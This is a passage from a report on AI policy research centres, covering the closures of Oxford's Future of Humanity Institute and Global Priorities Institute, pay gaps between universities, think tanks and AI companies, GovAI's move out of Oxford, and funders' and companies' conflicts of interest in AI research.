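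The remaining explanation is FHI's size, which plausibly strained the administration of the faculty that housed it. Asterisk described FHI as larger than the faculty, and as employing many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty had more academic staff, since it submitted the equivalent of 98 full-time posts to the 2021 research assessment, more than twice FHI's headcount at its peak. But its office, which was used to appointing a few philosophers a year, had to handle the 2018 grant, along with researchers from half a dozen disciplines, visitors, conferences and scholarships. FHI's own administrators were overwhelmed too. Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that the institute praised people for working "stupidly hard" instead of fixing the cause, and Flynn wrote that the work had damaged some colleagues' health and family lives.

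This explanation does not require malice, and it matches the reason Bostrom says Oxford gave him. It also applies to FHI's internal organization. Sandberg admitted that the institute kept the informal habits of a small group for too long after it grew. An institute with three researchers could manage with a director who worked at night and avoided meetings, but once it had 40 staff, somebody had to spend a good part of each week with the faculty.

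At a pub gathering after FHI closed, the philosopher Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, called the closure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. The evidence mostly supports this. A large grant gave the faculty's office more work than it could handle, Bostrom neglected the people who could have helped, and by 2020 neither side trusted the other. Once the freeze began, FHI declined mostly because its staff were on short contracts. No one outside Oxford can judge whether the faculty could have chosen something milder than a freeze, because the faculty has never explained what it was trying to achieve.

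### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI looked like a safer kind of institute. It opened in January 2018 under the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. According to *Global Priorities Institute*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, it started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million more from two private donors.

The table lists Open Philanthropy's grants to GPI. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, published some of the sources for the later entries, including *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2022)* and *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)*. A dash means the funder did not state how long the grant would last.

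| Date | Amount | Length | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | £2.41 million, including a 2019 supplement | Five years | Three research fellows, two operations staff, a bigger office, visitors and seminars | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2020 | $3.30 million | — | More research fellows | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2021 | £2.39 million | Four years | General support | Good Ventures |
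| August 2022 | £2.01 million | Two years | General support | Good Ventures |
| February 2023 | £2.07 million | — | Operational costs | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | £2.40 million, in two grants | — | Operational costs | Open Philanthropy |

The grants total about $17.6 million, or a little over $2.3 million for each year that GPI existed. FHI received slightly more from the same funder. GPI's awards were spread more evenly than FHI's, and no single award was large enough to double the institute's size. Like FHI, GPI received some of its operating money through Effective Ventures.

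None of the grants was for a permanent post. In both 2018 and 2020 the foundation described the fellows it was funding as early-career and "non-tenured", and the economics post that GPI advertised was a four-year fellowship. The second director, Vivalt, had her permanent job at another university. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she explained that she was on leave from the University of Toronto and would return in the fall to teach. She planned to do more empirical economics, build a network of economists at other universities, and expand into psychology and possibly AI.

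The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had the kind of publication record in philosophy that a faculty would want. Its staff published in *Ethics*, *Noûs*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, all leading journals in the field. Its record in economics was more mixed. GPI credited papers in the *American Economic Review* and *Econometrica* to affiliates, who held posts elsewhere, while its own staff published in good but less prominent journals. It also held 20 academic workshops and ran a summer fellowship for young researchers.

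In November 2024, Asterisk cited GPI as evidence that an institute could get along with Oxford's philosophers, noting that it had survived the faculty's bureaucracy and was more "academically legible" than FHI. At the end of that month, *New Global Priorities Institute research agendas* (2024) set out GPI's new plans for research in philosophy, economics and psychology. A reader asked how GPI could widen its scope while its budget seemed to be shrinking. Open Philanthropy had listed no new grant to GPI for a year, the institute had not run its fellowship program, and the reader had the impression that it had stopped hiring postdoctoral researchers.

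Vivalt replied that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, a philosopher at the institute, would be acting director. She agreed that funding was "not as free as it was previously". But she called the reader's picture misleading, because GPI had other funders and a grant could pay for work many years ahead. The fellowship had paused mainly because it took so much of the researchers' time. She did not address the question about hiring.

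GPI closed eight months later, at the end of July 2025. In its closing statement it listed its publications and said that other researchers would continue the work, but it gave no reason for closing.

The most obvious possible reason for GPI's closure is a lack of money. The four-year grant of June 2021 would have run out in about June 2025, a month before GPI closed, and the last Open Philanthropy grant in the table dates from October 2023. The timing may be a coincidence. Vivalt had warned that the dates of grants did not show when GPI received the money, and nobody involved has linked the closure to a lack of funding. If funding did end in mid-2025, GPI could not have offered three-year contracts after mid-2022, and most of its fellows would have been applying for other jobs by the time Vivalt resigned.

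Losing the director could also have mattered, because finding a successor takes time and few established professors would leave a permanent post to run an institute with no guaranteed income. GPI may also have decided that it had done its job. Vivalt argued that most research of this kind now took place at other universities, that professors are tied to their own institutions, and that a successful GPI would have most of its influence through them. She meant this as a reason for GPI to become the center of a network, but someone who accepted her argument could equally conclude that the network no longer needed an institute in Oxford.

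There is no sign that the faculty treated GPI as it had treated FHI. No one has reported a freeze, and GPI's staff did not publicly complain about bureaucracy when it closed. This silence is weak evidence, since people who hope to work in Oxford again have good reason to be discreet.

GPI's program for people preparing for doctorates in economics placed its alumni well, listing 14 placements at universities including Stanford, MIT, Chicago and the London School of Economics. Its closing statement has no such list for the research fellows, so it is unclear how many of them found permanent posts. More is known about where FHI's researchers went. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, where he works on AI governance, Sandberg joined a new center for long-term futures research, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI.

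### Comparing the two closures

FHI shows that a well-funded center can close if its university will not let it hire. GPI could hire, and its staff wrote conventional academic papers of the kind philosophers admire, but it also closed.

GPI's publication record did not protect it, because good papers mainly help the people who write them. A fellow who publishes in *Ethics* has a better chance of a permanent job elsewhere, but even top grades in the research assessment would cover only about a third of the cost of a post at Oxford. The faculty therefore had little reason to pay for GPI's fellows once their grants had ended, though it had good reason to be pleased with them.

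Both institutes were also easy to close. A university that closes a department has to deal with its students, degrees and permanent professors, but the faculty could shrink FHI to nothing just by letting contracts expire.

Two institutes with the same host and the same main funder are too few to show which of these features mattered most. GPI lasted only seven years and FHI lasted nineteen, so one could argue that FHI, the eccentric institute, did better. FHI had about nine years to establish itself while it was small and had little money, before it became a burden on anyone.

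Some of those involved do not regard the closure as a failure. Shortly before the end, Bostrom wrote on his website that FHI had "basically served out its purpose", since many other organizations now did similar work. Sandberg passed on a friend's suggestion that every organization should close after 20 years and start again if anyone still needs it. But Bostrom reached this view after he had lost most of his staff to the freeze, and Sandberg thought that FHI could have achieved far more. In 2023 its senior staff were still looking for a way to keep it open.

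## Why do staff leave for AI companies and think tanks?

FHI shrank mainly because it could not hire, but centers also lose people they would like to keep. AI companies, think tanks and government bodies recruit from the same small group of researchers. Most pay more than universities, though they rarely offer a more secure job. Some give researchers access to unreleased AI models, and many let them work closer to decision-makers.

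### What the jobs pay

In December 2025, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was recruiting an assistant professor at a salary of £47,389 to £59,966, with funding for three years "in the first instance" (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)*, 2025). Applicants needed a doctorate and teaching experience. Besides doing research, the assistant professor would teach and examine master's students and help with admissions and administration.

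The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the think tank that left FHI in 2021, hires experienced researchers as fellows and people earlier in their careers as scholars. Neither job strictly requires a degree, according to GovAI's recruitment pages, *Research Fellow* and *Research Scholar*.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, employs social scientists as well as engineers. In June 2026 it advertised two comparable jobs. The *Research Engineer* job was on a team that studies how AI affects crime, psychological wellbeing and trust in information. The *Research Assistant* job was a six-month post for people such as recent master's graduates.

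Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has advertised at least three jobs that a center's staff might consider. *Policy Advisor, UK* is a London post that involves developing the company's positions on British laws and regulations. *Regional Research Economist, Economic Research*, also in London, involves working with governments and universities to measure AI's effects on the economy. *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026), in San Francisco, involves studying how people use Claude and how the model behaves.

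The table compares the middle of each British salary range with the middle of Cambridge's, which is about £53,700. A dash in the last column means the employer did not state a contract length.

| Employer and job | Annual salary | Midpoint as a multiple of Cambridge's | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge, assistant professor | £47,389–£59,966 | 1.0 | Three years at first |
| AI Security Institute, research assistant | £65,000–£75,000 | 1.3 | Six months |
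| GovAI, research scholar, London | £75,000–£95,000 | 1.6 | One year, not renewable |
| GovAI, research fellow, London | £84,000–£103,500 | 1.7 | Two years, renewable |
| AI Security Institute, research engineer | £65,000–£145,000 | 2.0 | — |
| Anthropic, policy adviser, London | £165,000–£185,000 | 3.3 | — |
| Anthropic, research economist, London | £180,000–£190,000 | 3.4 | — |
| Anthropic, research scientist, San Francisco | $350,000–$850,000 | Not comparable | — |

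These jobs require different qualifications. Anthropic's policy adviser needs at least seven years' experience in government or business, and its research scientist has to know machine learning, which rules out most philosophers and lawyers. The closest match for the Cambridge professor is probably the GovAI fellow, who needs several years of research or policy experience and earns about 75% more. The AI Security Institute's research assistant needs only a bachelor's degree, but the job's annual rate of pay is above the top of Cambridge's range.

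The pay gap between companies and think tanks is also wide in the United States. GovAI pays its fellows in Washington $134,500 to $170,000, and the lowest salary for Anthropic's research scientist role is about twice the top of that range. The policy adviser in London also receives shares in the company.

The institute's salaries combine ordinary civil service pay with an allowance. An engineer at its fourth level has a base salary of £47,355, which is £34 less than a new assistant professor earns at Cambridge. A "technical allowance" of £37,645 to £47,645 roughly doubles the base salary. The government's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary and does not count the allowance.

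Staff who leave a university don't always get a raise. In August 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, offered £45,000 to £50,000 for a fixed-term post at its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security.

A center with a large grant could match the better offers, but it would have to employ far fewer people. In the worked budget, £70,000 covered each researcher's salary, pension and employer's taxes, which fits a salary in the middle of Cambridge's range. If the director paid a salary of £93,750, the midpoint for a GovAI fellow in London, and pension and taxes rose in proportion, each post would cost about £152,000 in the first year instead of £100,000. The £10 million grant would then pay for five researchers over ten years instead of eight, or three if the director matched the salary of Anthropic's policy adviser. The director would also have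 to persuade the host department to pay the center's researchers far more than its own lecturers.

### Contracts and speed

Job security can't explain why people leave for a think tank. A GovAI fellow has a two-year contract and a GovAI scholar has to apply for another job after twelve months, while the Cambridge professor has a three-year contract.

But higher pay makes up for the shorter contract. A GovAI fellow in London earns £168,000 to £207,000 over two years, while the Cambridge professor earns about £142,000 to £180,000 over three, ignoring raises. Even with no income in the third year, a fellow at the bottom of GovAI's range would earn more than a professor at the bottom of Cambridge's.

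If the Cambridge post were permanent, a 35-year-old earning £53,700 could expect to make about £1.6 million over the next thirty years, even without a raise, and might well turn down a two-year job at £93,750. Universities have long relied on academics accepting lower pay in exchange for a secure job and the freedom to choose their research. Centers can seldom offer permanent posts, so they have to compete on pay, where they are weakest.

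Think tanks can also hire when they like. Cambridge advertised its professorship on 16 December, planned interviews for the week of 2 March and wanted the new professor to start by 1 September, eight and a half months after the advertisement. GovAI's process is not short either, with a reasoning test, paid work tests and two interviews, but GovAI runs it without outside faculty on the panel, and no host university can freeze its hiring.

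For researchers, working faster mostly means waiting less for permission. The AI Security Institute promises its staff enough operational support to "focus on research and ship quickly". Staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who struggled with the university's administration, would have found that promise appealing.

### Models, data and access to decision-makers

Some research on AI is only possible inside a company or with its cooperation. Anthropic's research scientists use an internal tool called Clio to analyze how people use Claude, and then help change the model. A university researcher can survey people about their use of chatbots, but can't study their conversations unless a company or its users share them.

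The AI Security Institute offers something in between. Its staff get "ample compute" (computing power) and access to several companies' models before release. Its human influence team recently completed what it calls the largest study so far of how persuasive conversational AI can be. The team also runs large trials that randomly assign participants to talk to different AI systems. A center in a philosophy faculty would find it hard to pay for such trials.

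Many governance questions do not need such access. In December 2025 GovAI published a report by Luca Righetti on what companies' tests of their models imply about the risk of bioterrorism. Righetti combined historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of similar past events to estimate that AI might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. The estimate assumes AI would let an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help them plan attacks. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and reached similar middle estimates, though all were very uncertain. A university center could have produced the same report if the companies published their test results.

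Access therefore matters most to people who study how models or their users behave. It matters less to a lawyer who works on liability or a philosopher who works on the moral status of AI, although they may still value talking to the engineers.

These jobs can also bring more influence on government than most university researchers have. The institute advertises "direct lines" to the prime minister's office, and Anthropic's policy adviser is the first contact for Parliament and regulators. Jade Leung, an early member of FHI's governance program, had become the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer by November 2025.

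Still, FHI's staff influenced policy from a university. According to Sandberg, at least eight of them spoke to the UK Parliament, several junior researchers worked temporarily in government, and Toby Ord advised the office of the UN secretary-general. A university researcher can tell a minister that both the government and the companies are wrong, while Anthropic's policy adviser speaks to Parliament on behalf of Anthropic.

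People who join a company usually lose some freedom to choose their questions. Anthropic wanted a research scientist who could "take direction" and did not need to pursue their own agenda. GovAI, a think tank, gives its fellows "substantial autonomy" over their projects and lets them decide how to publish. It does not submit to the REF, so fellows can write memos for officials without reducing a host department's funding. Someone who wants to do research full time may have more freedom there than in the Cambridge post, which includes teaching and administration.

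### Why GovAI left Oxford

GovAI is the clearest case of an AI policy group leaving a university, and its members have explained the move in two ways.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). By GovAI's own account, its history begins with a research group at Yale in 2016 and a program at Oxford in 2017, and it took its present name in 2018, as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2021 Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the university said he could not hold a dual appointment, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research center depended on his having one. GovAI then decided to become an independent nonprofit, with Dafoe as a co-leader.

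In his history of FHI, published three years later, Sandberg wrote that the team left to escape "bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration". He did not mention DeepMind in connection with the departure.

GovAI's account was written closer to the events and is more specific. But its members had a reason to be tactful in 2021, because five people from FHI, including Ord and Ben Garfinkel, hoped to take part in the new organization and still needed the university's approval. Sandberg wrote after Oxford had closed his institute, when he had nothing to lose by blaming the faculty and may have wanted to.

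The announcement also supports part of Sandberg's account. GovAI's members had already considered setting up a nonprofit because it would have "much lower administrative overhead" and more room to expand. Another reason they gave, unrelated to bureaucracy, was that most of GovAI's community already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

If Oxford had allowed the dual appointment, GovAI might have stayed for a while, since the refusal was the immediate cause of its departure, according to the announcement. But the faculty's hiring freeze would have kept shrinking the team, and GovAI would eventually have had to leave or close.

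If there had been no freeze and Oxford had still refused Dafoe, the university could have kept the center by appointing another director, though nobody is known to have tried. A capable successor was available in Garfinkel, who was already at FHI and now runs GovAI. However, FHI found it almost impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, and a new director would have taken over a team that could not hire.

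Dafoe's offer from DeepMind explains why GovAI left in 2021. The restrictions at Oxford explain why its members did not try harder to stay, and would probably have pushed the team out within a few years. The two accounts differ on who was responsible, since the announcement refers only to "the university" and Sandberg names the faculty. Oxford has not said whether the university or the faculty decided on Dafoe's appointment.

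The group Dafoe founded was also unusually easy to move. Within five years it had been based at Yale, moved to Oxford and become independent. A center built around one person's program can leave with that person, especially if its staff have no permanent posts to give up.

### GovAI outside the university

GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from around 30 a year earlier, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That is about as many as FHI had at its peak. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2024 and more than half of what Open Philanthropy gave FHI over the institute's life.

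GovAI's research team grew from 11 people to 17 in a year. Its annual report lists 28 publications, reports and working papers for 2025, on subjects such as rules for AI agents and the cost of building data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Not all of this work is GovAI's own, since one paper has 44 authors and another is by Ord, who works at Oxford.

Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their legal duties. GovAI's researchers also advised AI companies on their safety policies.

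In 2021, GovAI left a university that would not let it hire. In 2025, its largest program by number of people was a three-month fellowship for newcomers. It hosted 81 fellows that year, though the director's introduction to the report that gives this figure says 74. About 18,000 people applied, or more than 200 for each place.

LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* records that the Institute for Law & AI, another think tank, also grew in the same year, from 20 to 28 core staff. Interest in AI policy was rising generally, so GovAI might also have grown at a university that allowed it to hire, but it could not have done so at Oxford under the freeze.

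GovAI still needed administration after leaving the university. In 2025 it added at least 11 people in operations, including two hiring specialists, an office manager and a general counsel. It spent $2.4 million, about a fifth of its budget, on offices and equipment, including the one-time cost of fitting out new premises in London. A university would have provided much of this and charged for it as overhead. In its 2021 announcement, GovAI probably meant that it would face fewer procedures, and it seems to have been right, since it can hire a lawyer or rent an office when it needs one.

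GovAI also took a long time to become fully separate. It kept its British office in the city of Oxford until April 2025. It called 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization" and completed its first audit, for 2024, that year. Between leaving the university and 2024, it presumably relied on another organization for its legal and financial affairs.

GovAI still depends on soft money. Its funders in 2025 included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had also been FHI's main funder. Its fellows' contracts are as short as those at FHI were. Leaving Oxford gave GovAI control over its own hiring and spending, but not much more security for itself or its staff.

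### The moves of 2026

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who studies consciousness in animals and machines, joined Google DeepMind in May 2026. According to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*, he would work there on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and preparations for AI that can match humans at any intellectual task. Cambridge let him keep a part-time teaching and research role at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), where he is an associate director, though Oxford had refused this kind of arrangement.

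Shevlin's CV shows why such an offer might appeal to a center's staff. He came to CFI as a researcher in 2017, became a senior researcher in 2021 and took charge of its education programs in 2023. He sat on hiring committees for ten teaching staff, four of them at the level of Cambridge's established lecturers, but he lists no lectureship or professorship of his own there.

Cambridge stood to lose an experienced teacher when Shevlin joined DeepMind. He co-founded what he describes as the UK's first master's programs in AI ethics, designed and taught eleven postgraduate courses, and has supervised more than 30 master's dissertations since 2023. He still works at Cambridge part-time, so the university keeps access to most of that experience. But his directorship of a research program on kinds of intelligence ended in June, the month after he started at DeepMind.

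Dafoe's case was harder for a university to accommodate because he directed a center that studied how to regulate companies like DeepMind (the next section covers the conflicts of interest that such appointments create). Still, Cambridge kept part of an associate director's time and all of his center, while Oxford lost Dafoe and, with him, FHI's largest team.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, also moved to Google DeepMind in 2026. GovAI says its former staff and fellows have gone on to work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, governments and other think tanks, but it does not say how many joined each or when.

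Well-known moves are a poor guide to how many people leave, because newspapers report on philosophers who join AI companies but not on those who stay at universities. GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields. If that rate holds for the 81 fellows of 2025, about 49 of them will have such jobs by the end of 2026.

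This figure covers governance researchers, but it combines companies with government and think tanks, so it doesn't show how many researchers AI companies hired. Few of the fellows are likely to have left a university center for GovAI, because the program lasts three months and mainly helps people start or speed up their careers. The figure also includes some fellows who go from the think tank to a university for a higher degree. Counts of computer science professors who join companies wouldn't show how many governance researchers do the same, because companies pay for technical skills that most governance researchers don't have.

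Measuring centers' loss of staff would require following everyone who held a post at a group of centers and recording where each person worked a few years later. GovAI has begun to do this for its own programs and has a database of its former fellows' and scholars' careers. If universities did the same, they would know whether their researchers leave mainly to join companies or because their contracts end.

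### Did the centers lose, or did they succeed?

FHI's members often described departures as part of the plan. Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. It looked for neglected topics, showed that research on them could make progress, and attracted good people. Once a field could stand on its own, FHI let it go and moved on to the next. On this view, GovAI's growth is one of FHI's successes. Sandberg writes that AI governance grew in a few years from a small team, based mainly at FHI, into a worldwide network of think tanks and research institutes.

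An institute that had kept people like Leung and Jeffrey Ding for twenty years would probably have had less influence. Leung went into government. Ding, who wrote a widely read FHI report on China's AI capabilities in 2018, became an assistant professor at George Washington University. He sits on GovAI's board with Ord, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helen Toner, the interim executive director of CSET. Four of the five board members work at universities, so GovAI kept close ties with academics after it left Oxford.

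FHI did not choose when GovAI left. Sandberg called the move an "escape", which doesn't suggest a planned spin-off. He writes that later departures built up a group of new nonprofits but "severely reduced the Institute". If FHI had been able to replace the people who left, it could have started work on the next neglected topic. Instead, its new program on the ethics of digital minds had to develop while the institute was losing staff.

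The damage from departures depends largely on how quickly a center can hire. Suppose a center has ten researchers and three leave each year. If filling a post takes eight and a half months, as the Cambridge timetable allows, about two posts are empty at any time (3 × 8.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 2.1). The center can probably manage with four-fifths of its staff, and the people who leave take its ideas to companies and governments. If the host stops it from hiring and departures continue at the same rate, it has one researcher left after three years.

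The calculation treats all researchers as interchangeable, but a center suffers more from losing senior people. A 26-year-old who leaves for the AI Security Institute after two years has probably done what the center hoped for. If the director or head of teaching leaves, the center loses the person who wins its grants or supervises its students, and its short contracts and modest pay make a successor hard to find. Companies are also likely to want these senior people because of their established reputations.

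Losing teachers could eventually hurt the companies and think tanks too. GovAI can train someone for three months or a year, but it doesn't award degrees. Its executive director and its director of talent both earned their doctorates at Oxford. Cambridge is still expanding its teaching, and CSER has advertised for a professor who would help run a new master's program in global risk. If more people like Shevlin leave without staying on part-time, universities will train fewer of the graduates whom GovAI, the AI Security Institute and the companies want to hire.

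## How independent can a center be of its funders, its host and AI companies?

An AI policy center writes about rules that could cost companies a lot of money, and it usually depends on gifts from people with strong views about AI. Its researchers may still reach honest conclusions. When judging a center's independence, it helps to distinguish interference, in which a funder, company or host stops or changes a piece of work, from a conflict of interest, which only makes interference more likely.

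*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) uses a definition from research ethics, under which people have a conflict of interest when others rely on their judgment and some loyalty or interest tends to make that judgment less reliable than usual. People can have a conflict without ever acting on it, and an academic who also works for a company always has one. The public record of AI policy centers contains many conflicts of interest and very little proven interference, though interference is much easier to hide.

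### One foundation, most of the budget

CSET's *Funding Policy* lists donors by size of gift, so readers can estimate how much the Georgetown center has depended on its largest donor. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top band, for gifts of $10 million or more. Its three grants to the center between 2019 and 2021 total $101.9 million.

The list has 29 other donors, whose giving bands add up to between $7.9 million and about $66 million. Open Philanthropy's share was therefore between 61% and 93%, assuming that the list covers every gift since 2019 and that Open Philanthropy has given nothing more. The true share is probably toward the top of that range. For instance, the Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* page lists a grant of $250,000 to CSET, near the bottom of Rockefeller's band of $200,000 to $499,999.

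GovAI depended on the same foundation to a similar degree. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

| Center | Period | Largest funder | Share of known income |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019–2025 | Open Philanthropy | 61–93% |
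| GovAI | To July 2022 | Open Philanthropy | About 80% |
| FHI | 2005–2016 | Oxford Martin School | 60%, by Sandberg's estimate |

A funder with a share that large can influence a center without asking for anything. By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, and most of them would have lost their jobs if the foundation had stopped paying. An analyst in that position might drop a project that the funder would dislike, which would leave no published evidence of the funder's influence.

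Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the main funder of FHI, GPI, GovAI and CSET. Critics also worry that when several of these centers agree that a risk is serious, an official may take this as independent confirmation, although the same foundation chose to fund them all.

Open Philanthropy did choose people whose outlook it shared. It wrote on its page about the founding grant that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature, and that CSET might do harm by attracting regulators' attention too early. It went ahead partly because it believed CSET was cautious about this too. It also thought the founding director broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. The founding team included Helen Toner, now CSET's interim executive director, who had been a senior research analyst at the foundation.

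Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of the foundation's grants, also had a financial interest in AI. He invested in Anthropic in 2021. By late 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They will not profit personally, but any return will go to their philanthropy, so the money available for grants to AI policy centers still grows with Anthropic's value.

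The foundation could therefore have influenced CSET and had reasons to care what it published, but there is no public evidence that it stopped or altered a CSET report. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a 2026 article by student journalists, goes much further, alleging a "premeditated effort" by a network of nonprofits to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown in AI development. The article does not discuss CSET, and its evidence consists largely of past jobs, political donations, shared funders and accounts on an online forum. Those links show that the people involved know each other and probably think alike, but not that a funder told anyone what to conclude.

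### Does unrestricted money make researchers freer?

In response to such critics, CSET argues that a large general grant gives its researchers more freedom than a series of small ones. In CSET's announcement of the 2021 grant, its director, Dewey Murdick, said that researchers could pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". He also told Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, that the center had "more freedom to explore" (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant*).

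Rockefeller's $250,000 grant lasted fifteen months and had to pay for research and meetings on how the federal government could use generative AI for its citizens' well-being. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant was worth about $13 million a year. To raise the same sum from grants like Rockefeller's, CSET would need about 65 of them running at once, each on a topic that a funder had approved. Depending on such funding can steer a center's research, as it did at FHI, which worked for years on enhancement and insurance to pay its bills.

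This freedom has limits because a general grant still has a purpose. CSET's director of operations, Tessa Baker, told The Hoya that the foundation trusted the center to pursue the mission stated in the grant agreement. A CSET analyst could choose between studying Chinese military purchasing and American chip exports, but probably couldn't have spent three years on housing policy.

The center's publications are better evidence of its independence than its director's assurances. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI regulation, three CSET analysts argued in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that the ban would stifle innovation and endanger national security. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reprints part of the article. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the foundation's worry in 2019 about premature regulation, though the foundation may well have changed its mind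 by then. A center eager to please Google, one of CSET's largest donors that year, would also be unlikely to make this argument.

A center can still lose funding that is unrestricted. CSET's 2021 agreement with Open Philanthropy ran to 2025, and CSET's annual report doesn't list the foundation among that year's donors. The list covers new gifts, so CSET may still have been spending earlier money from Open Philanthropy. The two donors who gave $1 million or more were Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. If Open Philanthropy does not return, CSET will have to rely on smaller donors. The Hewlett Foundation, which also provided general support, gave CSET $275,000 for twelve months in October 2024, according to Hewlett's *Georgetown University* page.

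### How much research do AI companies pay for?

Besides Google.org, CSET's corporate donors include Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI, which gave smaller amounts. The same size bands suggest that all its corporate donors together gave less than 10% of its money. Adding the foundations of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, whose fortunes come from companies with a stake in AI, brings the maximum to about 17%. Companies can also pay to join a membership program for supporters who want to engage "more deeply" with CSET's experts.

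In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), the best-known study of the issue, Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from 14 large technology companies. They counted 49 of the professors as working on AI ethics because they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

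The funding sources of 33 of them were public. Of these, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies at some time. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted support during graduate study and past employment, including internships, the figure rose to 32 (97%).

These percentages leave out 16 people whose websites gave too little information. The true share with direct funding was between 39%, if none of the 16 had it, and 71%, if all of them did. Among professors who work on AI in general, 48 of the 83 with known funding (also 58%) had received company money, almost the same rate as among the ethicists. Companies therefore do not seem to have singled out ethicists, at least at these universities. The study covers only computer scientists, while many researchers at policy centers are philosophers, lawyers or political scientists.

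Abdalla and Abdalla said they could not prove that technology companies intended to influence academics. They knew the tobacco companies' intentions only because lawsuits had forced those companies to release internal documents. Their clearest evidence of interference concerns Google's own scientists. Leaked documents showed that Google told them to "strike a positive tone" in their research and required them to consult policy and public relations staff on some topics.

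Newer studies have looked at publications rather than people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Among papers published between 2018 and 2022, 12% of those with industry funding became highly cited, compared with 2% of those with no funding. The data cover technical research and end before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

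Social media research is closer to a policy center's work, because it often examines whether a company's product does harm. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had published with their employees, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. They found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers revealed one to readers. Among papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

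| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | AI ethics professors with direct company funding at any time | 58% of those with known funding |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | The same professors with any financial tie, including past jobs | 97% of those with known funding |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI conference papers that acknowledge industry funding, 2018–2022 | 10% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Social media papers with an author who had a recent tie | 49% |

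The figures differ so much mainly because the studies measured different things. A professor who interned at Google in 2009 counts toward the 97% but would not count toward the 10%. Papers also have several authors, so a few people can connect much of a field to industry. In the social media study, only 21% of the authors had an industry tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support.

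A company can change what a field knows without changing what any researcher thinks (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*). Suppose ten researchers study online misinformation, and each publishes one paper a year. Five mainly blame platform design, and five mainly blame users. A platform company then funds only the five who blame users, who hire assistants and publish two papers a year each. Two-thirds of the new papers now blame users, although all ten researchers are saying what they honestly believe.

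The data on social media research fit this explanation. Papers with company ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't prove that funding caused the difference. Researchers who study sharing may simply need more help from companies to run experiments. Several members of Bak-Coleman's team belong to a university center that has studied the same companies, so they have a professional interest in showing that independent research is scarce.

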